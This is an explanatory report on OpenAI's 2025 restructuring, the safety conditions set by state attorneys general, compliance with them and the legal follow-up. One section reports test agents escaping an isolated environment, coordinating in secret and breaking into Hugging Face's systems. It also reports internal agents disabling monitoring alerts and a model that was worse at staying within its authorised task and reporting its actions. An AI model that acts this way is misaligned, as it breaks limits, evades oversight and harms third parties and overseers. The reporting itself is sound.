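Not For Private Gain welcomed the reversal but warned that "control" could now mean much less. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business and could decide any question itself. A controlling shareholder can usually only elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions. The directors have their own legal duty, which in a PBC is to balance the mission against profit. If they put profit first and the nonprofit replaced them, the new directors would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The group therefore asked the attorneys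 general to have the mission's priority written into the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets its basic rules.

### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

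The nonprofit controls the company through a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake, which was smaller than Microsoft's. The Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. New investors can therefore reduce the nonprofit's 26 percent without affecting its right to appoint the board.

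Other shareholders can interfere only by voting to remove directors. Removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 percentages, and assuming one vote per share, everyone except the nonprofit held 74 percent. Holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to vote together to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. They would need Microsoft, because the rest held only 47 percent. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

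The charity and the company have almost the same directors, which is a bigger weakness. OpenAI said this overlap would "avoid fragmented governance", but it also means that if the company's directors neglected the mission, the decision to dismiss them would rest mostly with those same directors.

Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, negotiated terms for agreeing to it. It gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reports. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until somebody verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Its broader rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which the nonprofit was supposed to govern, but Not For Private Gain reports that this exclusion is gone.

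### What the attorneys general required

Bonta set out his conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, which he and the nonprofit agreed to the day before the deal closed. Jennings put very similar conditions in a separate Statement of No Objection. Some of the conditions also appear in the company's charter or in its contracts with the nonprofit, which affects who can enforce them.

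| Condition | Where it is binding, besides the MOU | Who can enforce it there |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | Company charter | Shareholders, including the nonprofit |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters | Company charter | Shareholders, including the nonprofit |
| The SSC has an effective right of approval over company actions on safety and security | Contract between the nonprofit and the company | The nonprofit |
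| The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | The nonprofit board's grant of authority, supported by the same contract | The nonprofit |
| The SSC's chair does not sit on the company's board | Nowhere stated | Nobody |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Nowhere stated | Nobody |
| The nonprofit gives Bonta 21 days' notice of listed changes | Nowhere stated | Nobody |

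Bonta can enforce all seven through the MOU, under which disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. However, the MOU sets no fines, and the other party to it is the nonprofit, not the PBC. If the company ignored a condition, his most direct claim would be that the nonprofit had failed to use its powers over the company. In Delaware, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to her press release, she decided not to object on the condition that the commitments are kept.

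The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide a safety or security question. Normally, a PBC's directors would have to weigh the danger of a new model against what shareholders would lose from a delay. The term partly meets Not For Private Gain's request. But the directors can still balance the mission against profit on everything else, and the group regrets that the term does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying.

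A shareholder could in theory sue directors who broke this duty, but shareholders other than the nonprofit have little reason to demand less profit. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that only significant shareholders can enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit, and that there was no reported case of anyone doing so. The nonprofit is the one large shareholder with a duty to the mission, so enforcement again depends on its board.

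The SSC gives that board a more direct power, because it can stop a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly see, and any further information they get about safety. The other SSC members may sit on both boards.

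The committee's powers are hard to judge from outside. The MOU refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not published. The nonprofit must notify Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority.

The 21-day rule covers four decisions by the nonprofit:

- agreeing to a change of control of the company
- agreeing to change the company's mission
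- agreeing to weaken the Class N shares' rights in the charter
- moving either organisation's headquarters out of California

Bonta would get advance notice but could not veto the change. He would have three weeks to investigate and, if he objects, go to court. The nonprofit would pay for any experts he hires. The three weeks start only once the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts. The MOU also lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the nonprofit's Class N shares. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and require notice, but the nonprofit would lose its powers to appoint directors and approve major changes.

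The MOU also contains less prominent promises. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year and give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. (The Charter is separate from the company's legal charter.) Not For Private Gain called this valuable, but noted that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

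### Whether the charity got a fair deal

Under the caps, the nonprofit would have been entitled to every dollar left after investors and employees had received what they were owed. It now gets 26 cents of each dollar, but it no longer has to wait for others to reach their caps. Press reports in 2023 put its previous stake at only about 2 percent, so the nonprofit is much better off under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful but does not make enough to reach the caps.

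Ignoring that small earlier stake and any later dilution, it is possible to work out where the nonprofit starts to lose. Let V be the total value that OpenAI produces for its owners and C the most that everyone else could have received under the caps. Above the caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C. It now receives 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit gains from the new arrangement if OpenAI produces less than about $1.35 trillion and loses if it produces more. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps and would now receive $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the real threshold.

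The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion. That would offset only part of the loss in the example above. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, which might influence the SSC when it decides whether to release a model.

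For investors, lifting the caps matters most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. Obsolete uses an economist's estimates of what AGI might be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that under the caps, while a 27 percent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion. The estimate is very speculative, but the caps existed for outcomes like this. In a post titled *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

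The attorneys general took a different view. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and said she aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it was treated fairly. Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI assured him that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Both attorneys general were also comparing the deal with OpenAI's first plan, which would have given the nonprofit a smaller stake and no control. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) accepted that OpenAI was better for the changes they had requested. He emphasised what the nonprofit could now do with its shares, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

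In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, mainly because of the mission-only duty and the SSC's powers, but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Since 2019, the nonprofit had lost its management of the business, its right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the caps. Markov, who had called the Charter a smokescreen, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He thought the overlap between the boards mattered somewhat less because the nonprofit's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

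The group doubted that a few part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees. It asked OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and outside experts, neither of which the MOU requires.

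## Have the safety conditions placed on OpenAI held?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached 20 conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked each against public evidence and could confirm that OpenAI was meeting five.

| Rating in early September 2026 | Number of conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Charter still published; SSC can halt releases |
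| Presumed compliant | 8 | 21 days' notice of major changes; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and board committees |
| Deadline not yet reached | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; a public report on the mission |

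The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it credits OpenAI where the evidence supports it. The eight "presumed" ratings mean only that nobody has reported a breach. Several of those conditions concern private events that outsiders cannot check, such as company executives' regular meetings with the attorneys general. Most of the five confirmed conditions required OpenAI to leave something as it was. The three the group doubts depend much more on how people behave.

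### Two directors out of eleven

The nonprofit had a year to name a second director who would not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

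Christiano is an unusually critical choice for the board. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that when he announced the move, he warned of a substantial risk that people would soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and permanently. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring that risk down to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it tried.

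Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. Because of his appointment, he now has to stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government has lost his expert help in evaluating the models of OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI's own.

The nonprofit's board has 11 members, and the other nine still sit on the company's board too. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to dismiss a company director, so at least four people would have to vote against a fellow member of the company's board. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a business that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

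The *OpenAI Report Card*, which an advocacy coalition published a year after the deal, calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step that looked like public relations. The appointment came seven weeks early, though the nonprofit did wait until OpenAI was in trouble over safety. The coalition also writes that "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so its low grades were predictable. The report's links to court filings and press reports, especially on what OpenAI's insiders own, are more useful than the grades.

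### Insiders' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Much of this information came out through *Musk v. Altman*. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes three relationships in particular.

| Company | Business with OpenAI | Insider's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a maker of AI chips | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the MOU | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares |
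| Helion Energy, a fusion start-up | Talks about selling power to OpenAI | Altman holds about $1.7 billion in shares |
| Sierra, which sells customer-service AI | A partner in OpenAI's "Frontier" programme | Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, is chief executive |

Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The holdings alone do not establish the pattern of self-dealing that the coalition alleges, because OpenAI has to buy chips and electricity, and a director with a conflict of interest can stay out of the decision. As with Memorial Sloan Kettering's licence to Paige, an outsider would need to know who approved each contract and how the price compared with other offers.

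The conditions do little to provide that information. They require OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not published the details. They also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board meets the requirement if "independent" only means not working for the company. Not For Private Gain thinks a majority of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment.

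Charity law's rules against enriching insiders are also harder to apply here than to the $40 million dataset, because the company, not the nonprofit, signs these contracts. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### One word in a tax filing

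Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's nonprofit had changed its mission statement in its 2024 tax return, which became public in November 2025. In earlier returns, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, it is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim takes this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

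The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the change to the mission line on OpenAI's tax return when it says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. A charity can reword that line every year without changing its legal purpose. The MOU fixes the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to that mission since the restructuring. The new line also matches the wording OpenAI has used in its Charter since 2018, and the Charter lists long-term safety among its principles.

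Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question, and the mission is now a single clause about benefiting everyone. A director who wants to release a risky model could argue in good faith that humanity will benefit from having it sooner. That argument would have been harder to win if the certificate had included the word "safely".

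### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of the conditions came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and says they accessed five customer datasets.

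Not For Private Gain's account suggests that OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- **12 May:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using an improvised message board. Staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
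- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The evidence points more clearly to carelessness than to directors putting money first. Staff decided to continue in June and July, and it is unclear whether any director knew. If the decision never reached the board, every director could have obeyed the rule without affecting it. The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so these tests were within its remit. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing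 the investigation, but has not explained what the committee knew beforehand.

OpenAI's defence is that other companies have the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have also had models gain unauthorised access to outside systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the worst. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their cyber abilities. This was sensible, since a test of a restrained model may miss what it can do, but it was also a reason to watch those models more closely than others.

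### Monitoring, written rules and safety teams

The gaps in monitoring went beyond the July tests. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Not For Private Gain also cites an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on 26 August, though the conditions required neither.

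OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release, was also out of date. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025, before the recapitalization. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, on the understanding that OpenAI would write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated its new model, Astra, as critical for cyber operations without having written those safeguards.

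In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It also introduced new monitoring and accepted a substantial computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI was writing the rules for Astra after it had built the model, when investors and customers were already waiting for it.

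A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has caused more argument. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with new laws, including California's SB 53, which lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models released outside the company, and it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical ability in certain areas. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI has kept its stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework but put weaker ones in the document that exposes it to penalties under SB 53.

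The *OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own list includes two that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, before the conditions existed. These were the team led by Leike and Sutskever, dissolved in May, and the AGI Readiness team, dissolved later that year. The other two are Mission Alignment and Preparedness, and the coalition says that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The MOU does not oblige OpenAI to keep any particular team, and a company can close a team and give its work to others.

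The MOU requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full time for the SSC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description, because on paper the nonprofit has the final say over the company's safety decisions.

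### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power also comes from the trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had resisted. But it is unclear when these delays happened. OpenAI (2025) said in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns, so some or all of the delays may predate the conditions.

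In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task and the other tested whether it reported its actions.

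It is still unclear whether the SSC or management made the decision. Jain, who explained it, works for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) calls it OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

If management decided alone, OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily giving up a product for safety, but we would learn little from the decision about the SSC, whose special power is to stop a model that management wants to release. If the committee overruled management, this would be the clearest case so far of the conditions working. OpenAI could say who decided in its first annual report on the mission, which was due by late October and had not appeared by early September. Jackson thinks the more important problem is that a private company makes such decisions at all.

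On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI proposed going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face incident occurred, before any request to release a model. OpenAI says it is building towards the full version.

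### Why California sued under other laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

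Bonta did not bring the case as a breach of the MOU. He used California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be:

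$2,500 × 80 × 2 = $400,000

That penalty is trivial for OpenAI, though the total could be far higher because California courts sometimes count violations by the number of people a company misled. Even so, the court order is probably more important, since it could dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

These laws have practical advantages over the charity conditions. They apply directly to the company, whereas the MOU is an agreement with the nonprofit and sets no fines. Bonta also does not have to prove what directors were thinking. To show a breach of the rule on safety decisions, he would need evidence that directors had considered shareholders' money, and none may exist if the decision never reached them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. He can therefore hold a company accountable for a voluntary safety promise that appears in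 neither the MOU nor the framework published for SB 53. Companies may respond by promising less, however.

The case also suggests that the MOU did not give Bonta enough information. Not For Private Gain reports that the conditions require senior company executives to be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly. Bonta still served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI responded with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the right to meetings was not an adequate substitute for the power to demand documents.

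If Bonta sued the nonprofit, it would have to pay any penalty out of charitable assets that he is supposed to protect. An order to change how the company tests models would avoid that problem. The MOU remains in force, so Bonta could still bring a separate claim that the nonprofit failed to supervise the company.

OpenAI denies that it has been evasive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, as Boone reports. Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates and monitors models from training to release.

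Delaware's Department of Justice, which Jennings leads, is also investigating OpenAI. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the department had served the company with a subpoena.

Most other states have no agreement like the MOU with OpenAI, but they can still enforce consumer protection law. As a result, OpenAI now faces far more enforcers as a seller of products than as a charity. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an inquiry into OpenAI's user safety, data practices and treatment of children. New York demanded records on advertising, health data and attempts to keep people using the product, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating. At least eight states have since sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT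 users. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### $167 billion in one company

The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had become the largest US charity by estimated assets. The foundation's tax filing, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), values its interest in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million.

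The OpenAI Foundation gave $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is a small share of its $167 billion in assets, but it had held its new stake for only two months. Giving has since increased. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that over the past eight months the foundation has approved grants worth $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. A private foundation generally has to distribute about 5 percent of its assets a year, which would be $8.35 billion here. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. It also cannot easily sell its shares, because they have no public market.

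The nonprofit's wealth is concentrated in OpenAI, which may matter more for safety than how quickly it gives money away. If the company's value falls by 1 percent, the nonprofit's equity loses about $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. An SSC member who votes to halt a promising model could therefore cost the charity a year's worth of medical research grants. The members' duty is to the mission, and they may well accept that cost, but a regulator with no shares in OpenAI would not have to.

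Others may also want the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5 percent of their equity, without saying where its own shares would come from. If the nonprofit supplied them all, it would lose nearly a fifth of its 26 percent stake, while the other shareholders would lose nothing.

### What a stock market listing would change

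OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain expected the listing in 2027 or sooner. Selling ordinary shares would not by itself affect the nonprofit's Class N shares or its right to appoint the company's directors. If the listing required a change that weakened those rights, the nonprofit would have to approve the change in writing and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. The SSC's approval right rests on an unpublished contract, so Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right will also survive the listing.

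A listing would improve disclosure. The SEC requires listed companies to report significant deals in which directors or executives have a material interest, so the public would not need another lawsuit to learn about contracts like the one with Cerebras. Investors could also sue if OpenAI misled them about safety problems that later hurt the share price.

Going public would also make the company's public benefit duty easier to enforce. In a private Delaware PBC, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion in shares. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough. A small group of shareholders who care about the mission could afford that, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the directors put the mission too far ahead of profit.

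A smaller stake would make the nonprofit somewhat more vulnerable in a dispute over directors. While it owns 26 percent, removing a director it supports would take the votes of about 90 percent of the other shares. If new shares reduced its stake to 20 percent, 83 percent of the others would be enough. After a listing, the nonprofit could also sell some of its own shares to make its grants less dependent on the company's success, but it would then have fewer votes to defend a director who had put safety first.

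## What happened to missions when nonprofits in other fields turned commercial?

OpenAI's recapitalization is only a year old, so it is too early to tell whether its mission will last. Nonprofits in health insurance, hospital care, small loans and online education turned commercial years or decades earlier, and some have left records good enough to test whether missions drift after such a change.

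### How mission drift is supposed to work

In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) examine organisations that pursue a social mission by selling goods or services. They call these organisations hybrids and identify two problems in governing them. Managers have to meet both a financial goal and a social one, and they answer to several groups that want different things.

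Drift then happens in small steps, without anyone having to decide to abandon the mission. A charity that starts selling a service needs customers, and it may need investors to grow. Both can take their money elsewhere, so managers learn to satisfy them first. The people the charity is meant to serve may be its customers, but if they are poor, ill or badly informed, they can't put much pressure on managers. Managers also see revenue every month as a single number, while there is no agreed measure of a community's health. When revenue and the mission conflict, managers tend to favor revenue because it is easier to measure.

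How an organisation drifts from its mission depends on how it earns its money. Ebrahim and colleagues call an organisation an integrated hybrid if the same activity earns its income and serves its mission, as when a lender makes small loans to poor people. Such a lender can drift by charging more or seeking richer borrowers. A differentiated hybrid earns its income through a separate activity, like a museum with a gift shop, and drifts if it starts to put the shop ahead of the collection. In both kinds, the board is largely responsible for deciding which goal to sacrifice when the two conflict.

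The theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because most organisations change over ten years and a critic can call any change mission drift. A fair test compares converted organisations with similar ones that stayed nonprofit. If both groups treated people equally well, even in ways that customers and investors could not see, that would count against the theory. If the decline began before the conversion, a shortage of money might have caused both. If organisations that never converted drifted just as far, changing legal form could not be the main cause.

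### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, put much of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for $517 million. California expected a charity that became a company to give its full value to charitable purposes. But Blue Cross itself remained a nonprofit, so it was unclear whether it owed anything.

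When the insurer later decided to convert fully, it offered charities $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state official who had to approve the conversion, refused. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, he said the offer was nowhere near the value the insurer had built up as a charity.

Mendoza's department hired independent consultants to value the company. They had a good starting point because investors were already trading WellPoint's shares. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reports that the state required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80 percent stake to charity. Under the plan, WellPoint would also pay its shareholders $10 a share in cash, most of it to Blue Cross, the largest shareholder.

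Two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). That was 32 times the first offer. The consultants also advised on the foundations' missions and governance, and a consortium of executive search firms helped choose the Endowment's board. Both foundations still exist 30 years later, and the California Endowment says it has more than $3 billion in assets.

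The state therefore preserved the charity's money but not the nonprofit insurer. A foundation can pay for a clinic in a poor district, but it has no say over what WellPoint charges for a policy or which claims it pays. Regulators elsewhere sometimes chose to keep the insurer. Gray (2003) reports that by 2003, Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans had converted in more than a dozen states, but Maryland and Kansas had rejected proposals and a plan in North Carolina had withdrawn one.

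### Two studies of hospitals

Hospitals are a better test of mission drift because hundreds have converted and researchers can count patient deaths. The two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

*Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) starts from the same problem as Hansmann. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a hospital a fixed price for each stay, whatever the quality. A hospital that wants more profit can therefore save money on care that patients can't judge while spending on things they notice, such as nice rooms. Letting more patients die on the ward would be risky, but if a patient dies at home eight months later because nobody planned their aftercare, outsiders will rarely connect the death with the hospital.

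They therefore looked at deaths up to a year after admission. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) studied a later wave of conversions, matching each converted hospital with up to three nonprofits of similar size, location and teaching status (*Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

| | Picone and colleagues | Joynt, Orav and Jha |
|---|---|---|
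| Period | 1984–1995 | 2002–2010 |
| Hospitals that became for-profit | 133, from government or nonprofit ownership | 237 |
| Compared with | The same hospitals at least five years before conversion, adjusting for trends at other hospitals | 631 similar hospitals that did not convert |
| Patients | 73,503 admissions, of which 2,592 were at these 133 hospitals | Medicare patients |
| Deaths | Risk of dying within a year up 9 percentage points, 1–2 years after conversion | No difference |
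| Finances | Operating margin up 6 percentage points after three years or more | Margins improved |

A rise of 9 points is very large, since about 27 percent of patients in the sample died within a year. Picone and colleagues also found signs of a cause. Total pay fell sharply in the year of conversion, by much more than staff numbers, which suggests hospitals lost their more skilled employees. Staff numbers were lowest one to two years after conversion, when deaths peaked. Medicare's payments per stay did not rise, so the extra profit probably came from lower costs.

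In their study, deaths did not rise before conversion, so hospitals already in decline do not explain the result. The 81 hospitals that changed from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership had no similar rise, so the disruption of changing owners is not a good explanation either.

However, the estimate is imprecise. The averages reported in the study imply only about 200 admissions to converted hospitals one to two years after conversion. A 9-point rise among 200 patients is about 18 extra deaths, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 17 points. In the main analysis, the difference had disappeared three or more years after conversion, but a second version comparing hospitals within the same area still showed a 5-point rise.

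Both studies covered the two years after conversion, so the length of follow-up doesn't explain why the later one found nothing, but the choice of measure might. In the earlier study, deaths within 30 days rose by about 3 points, which could have been chance, so researchers who count only early deaths could miss the problem. Hospitals may also have changed. Medicare began publishing comparisons of hospital quality in 2005, which gave managers a reason to protect at least the published figures. Or the earlier result may have been partly luck, although The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that other data from the 1990s also tended to link conversion with more deaths.

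Jha concluded that focusing on a hospital's for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction", the Harvard Gazette (2014) reported. That is reasonable advice for a regulator who can measure quality directly. The later study also found that converted hospitals treated as many poor and minority patients as before, which is evidence against mission drift in whom they served. But drift should be worst where nobody is measuring, so good results on published measures are weaker evidence about everything else.

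The most useful finding may be that the rise in deaths faded. Picone and colleagues suggest that managers saw the results of their cuts and partly reversed them. If so, the hospitals corrected their mistake only after patients had died from it.

### Compartamos and the price of a small loan

Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began in 1990 with grants from donors, including CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people. Compartamos's borrowers, mostly women running small businesses, met in groups and covered for members who couldn't pay. The lender became a for-profit company in 2000 and a bank in 2006, and it listed its shares in April 2007.

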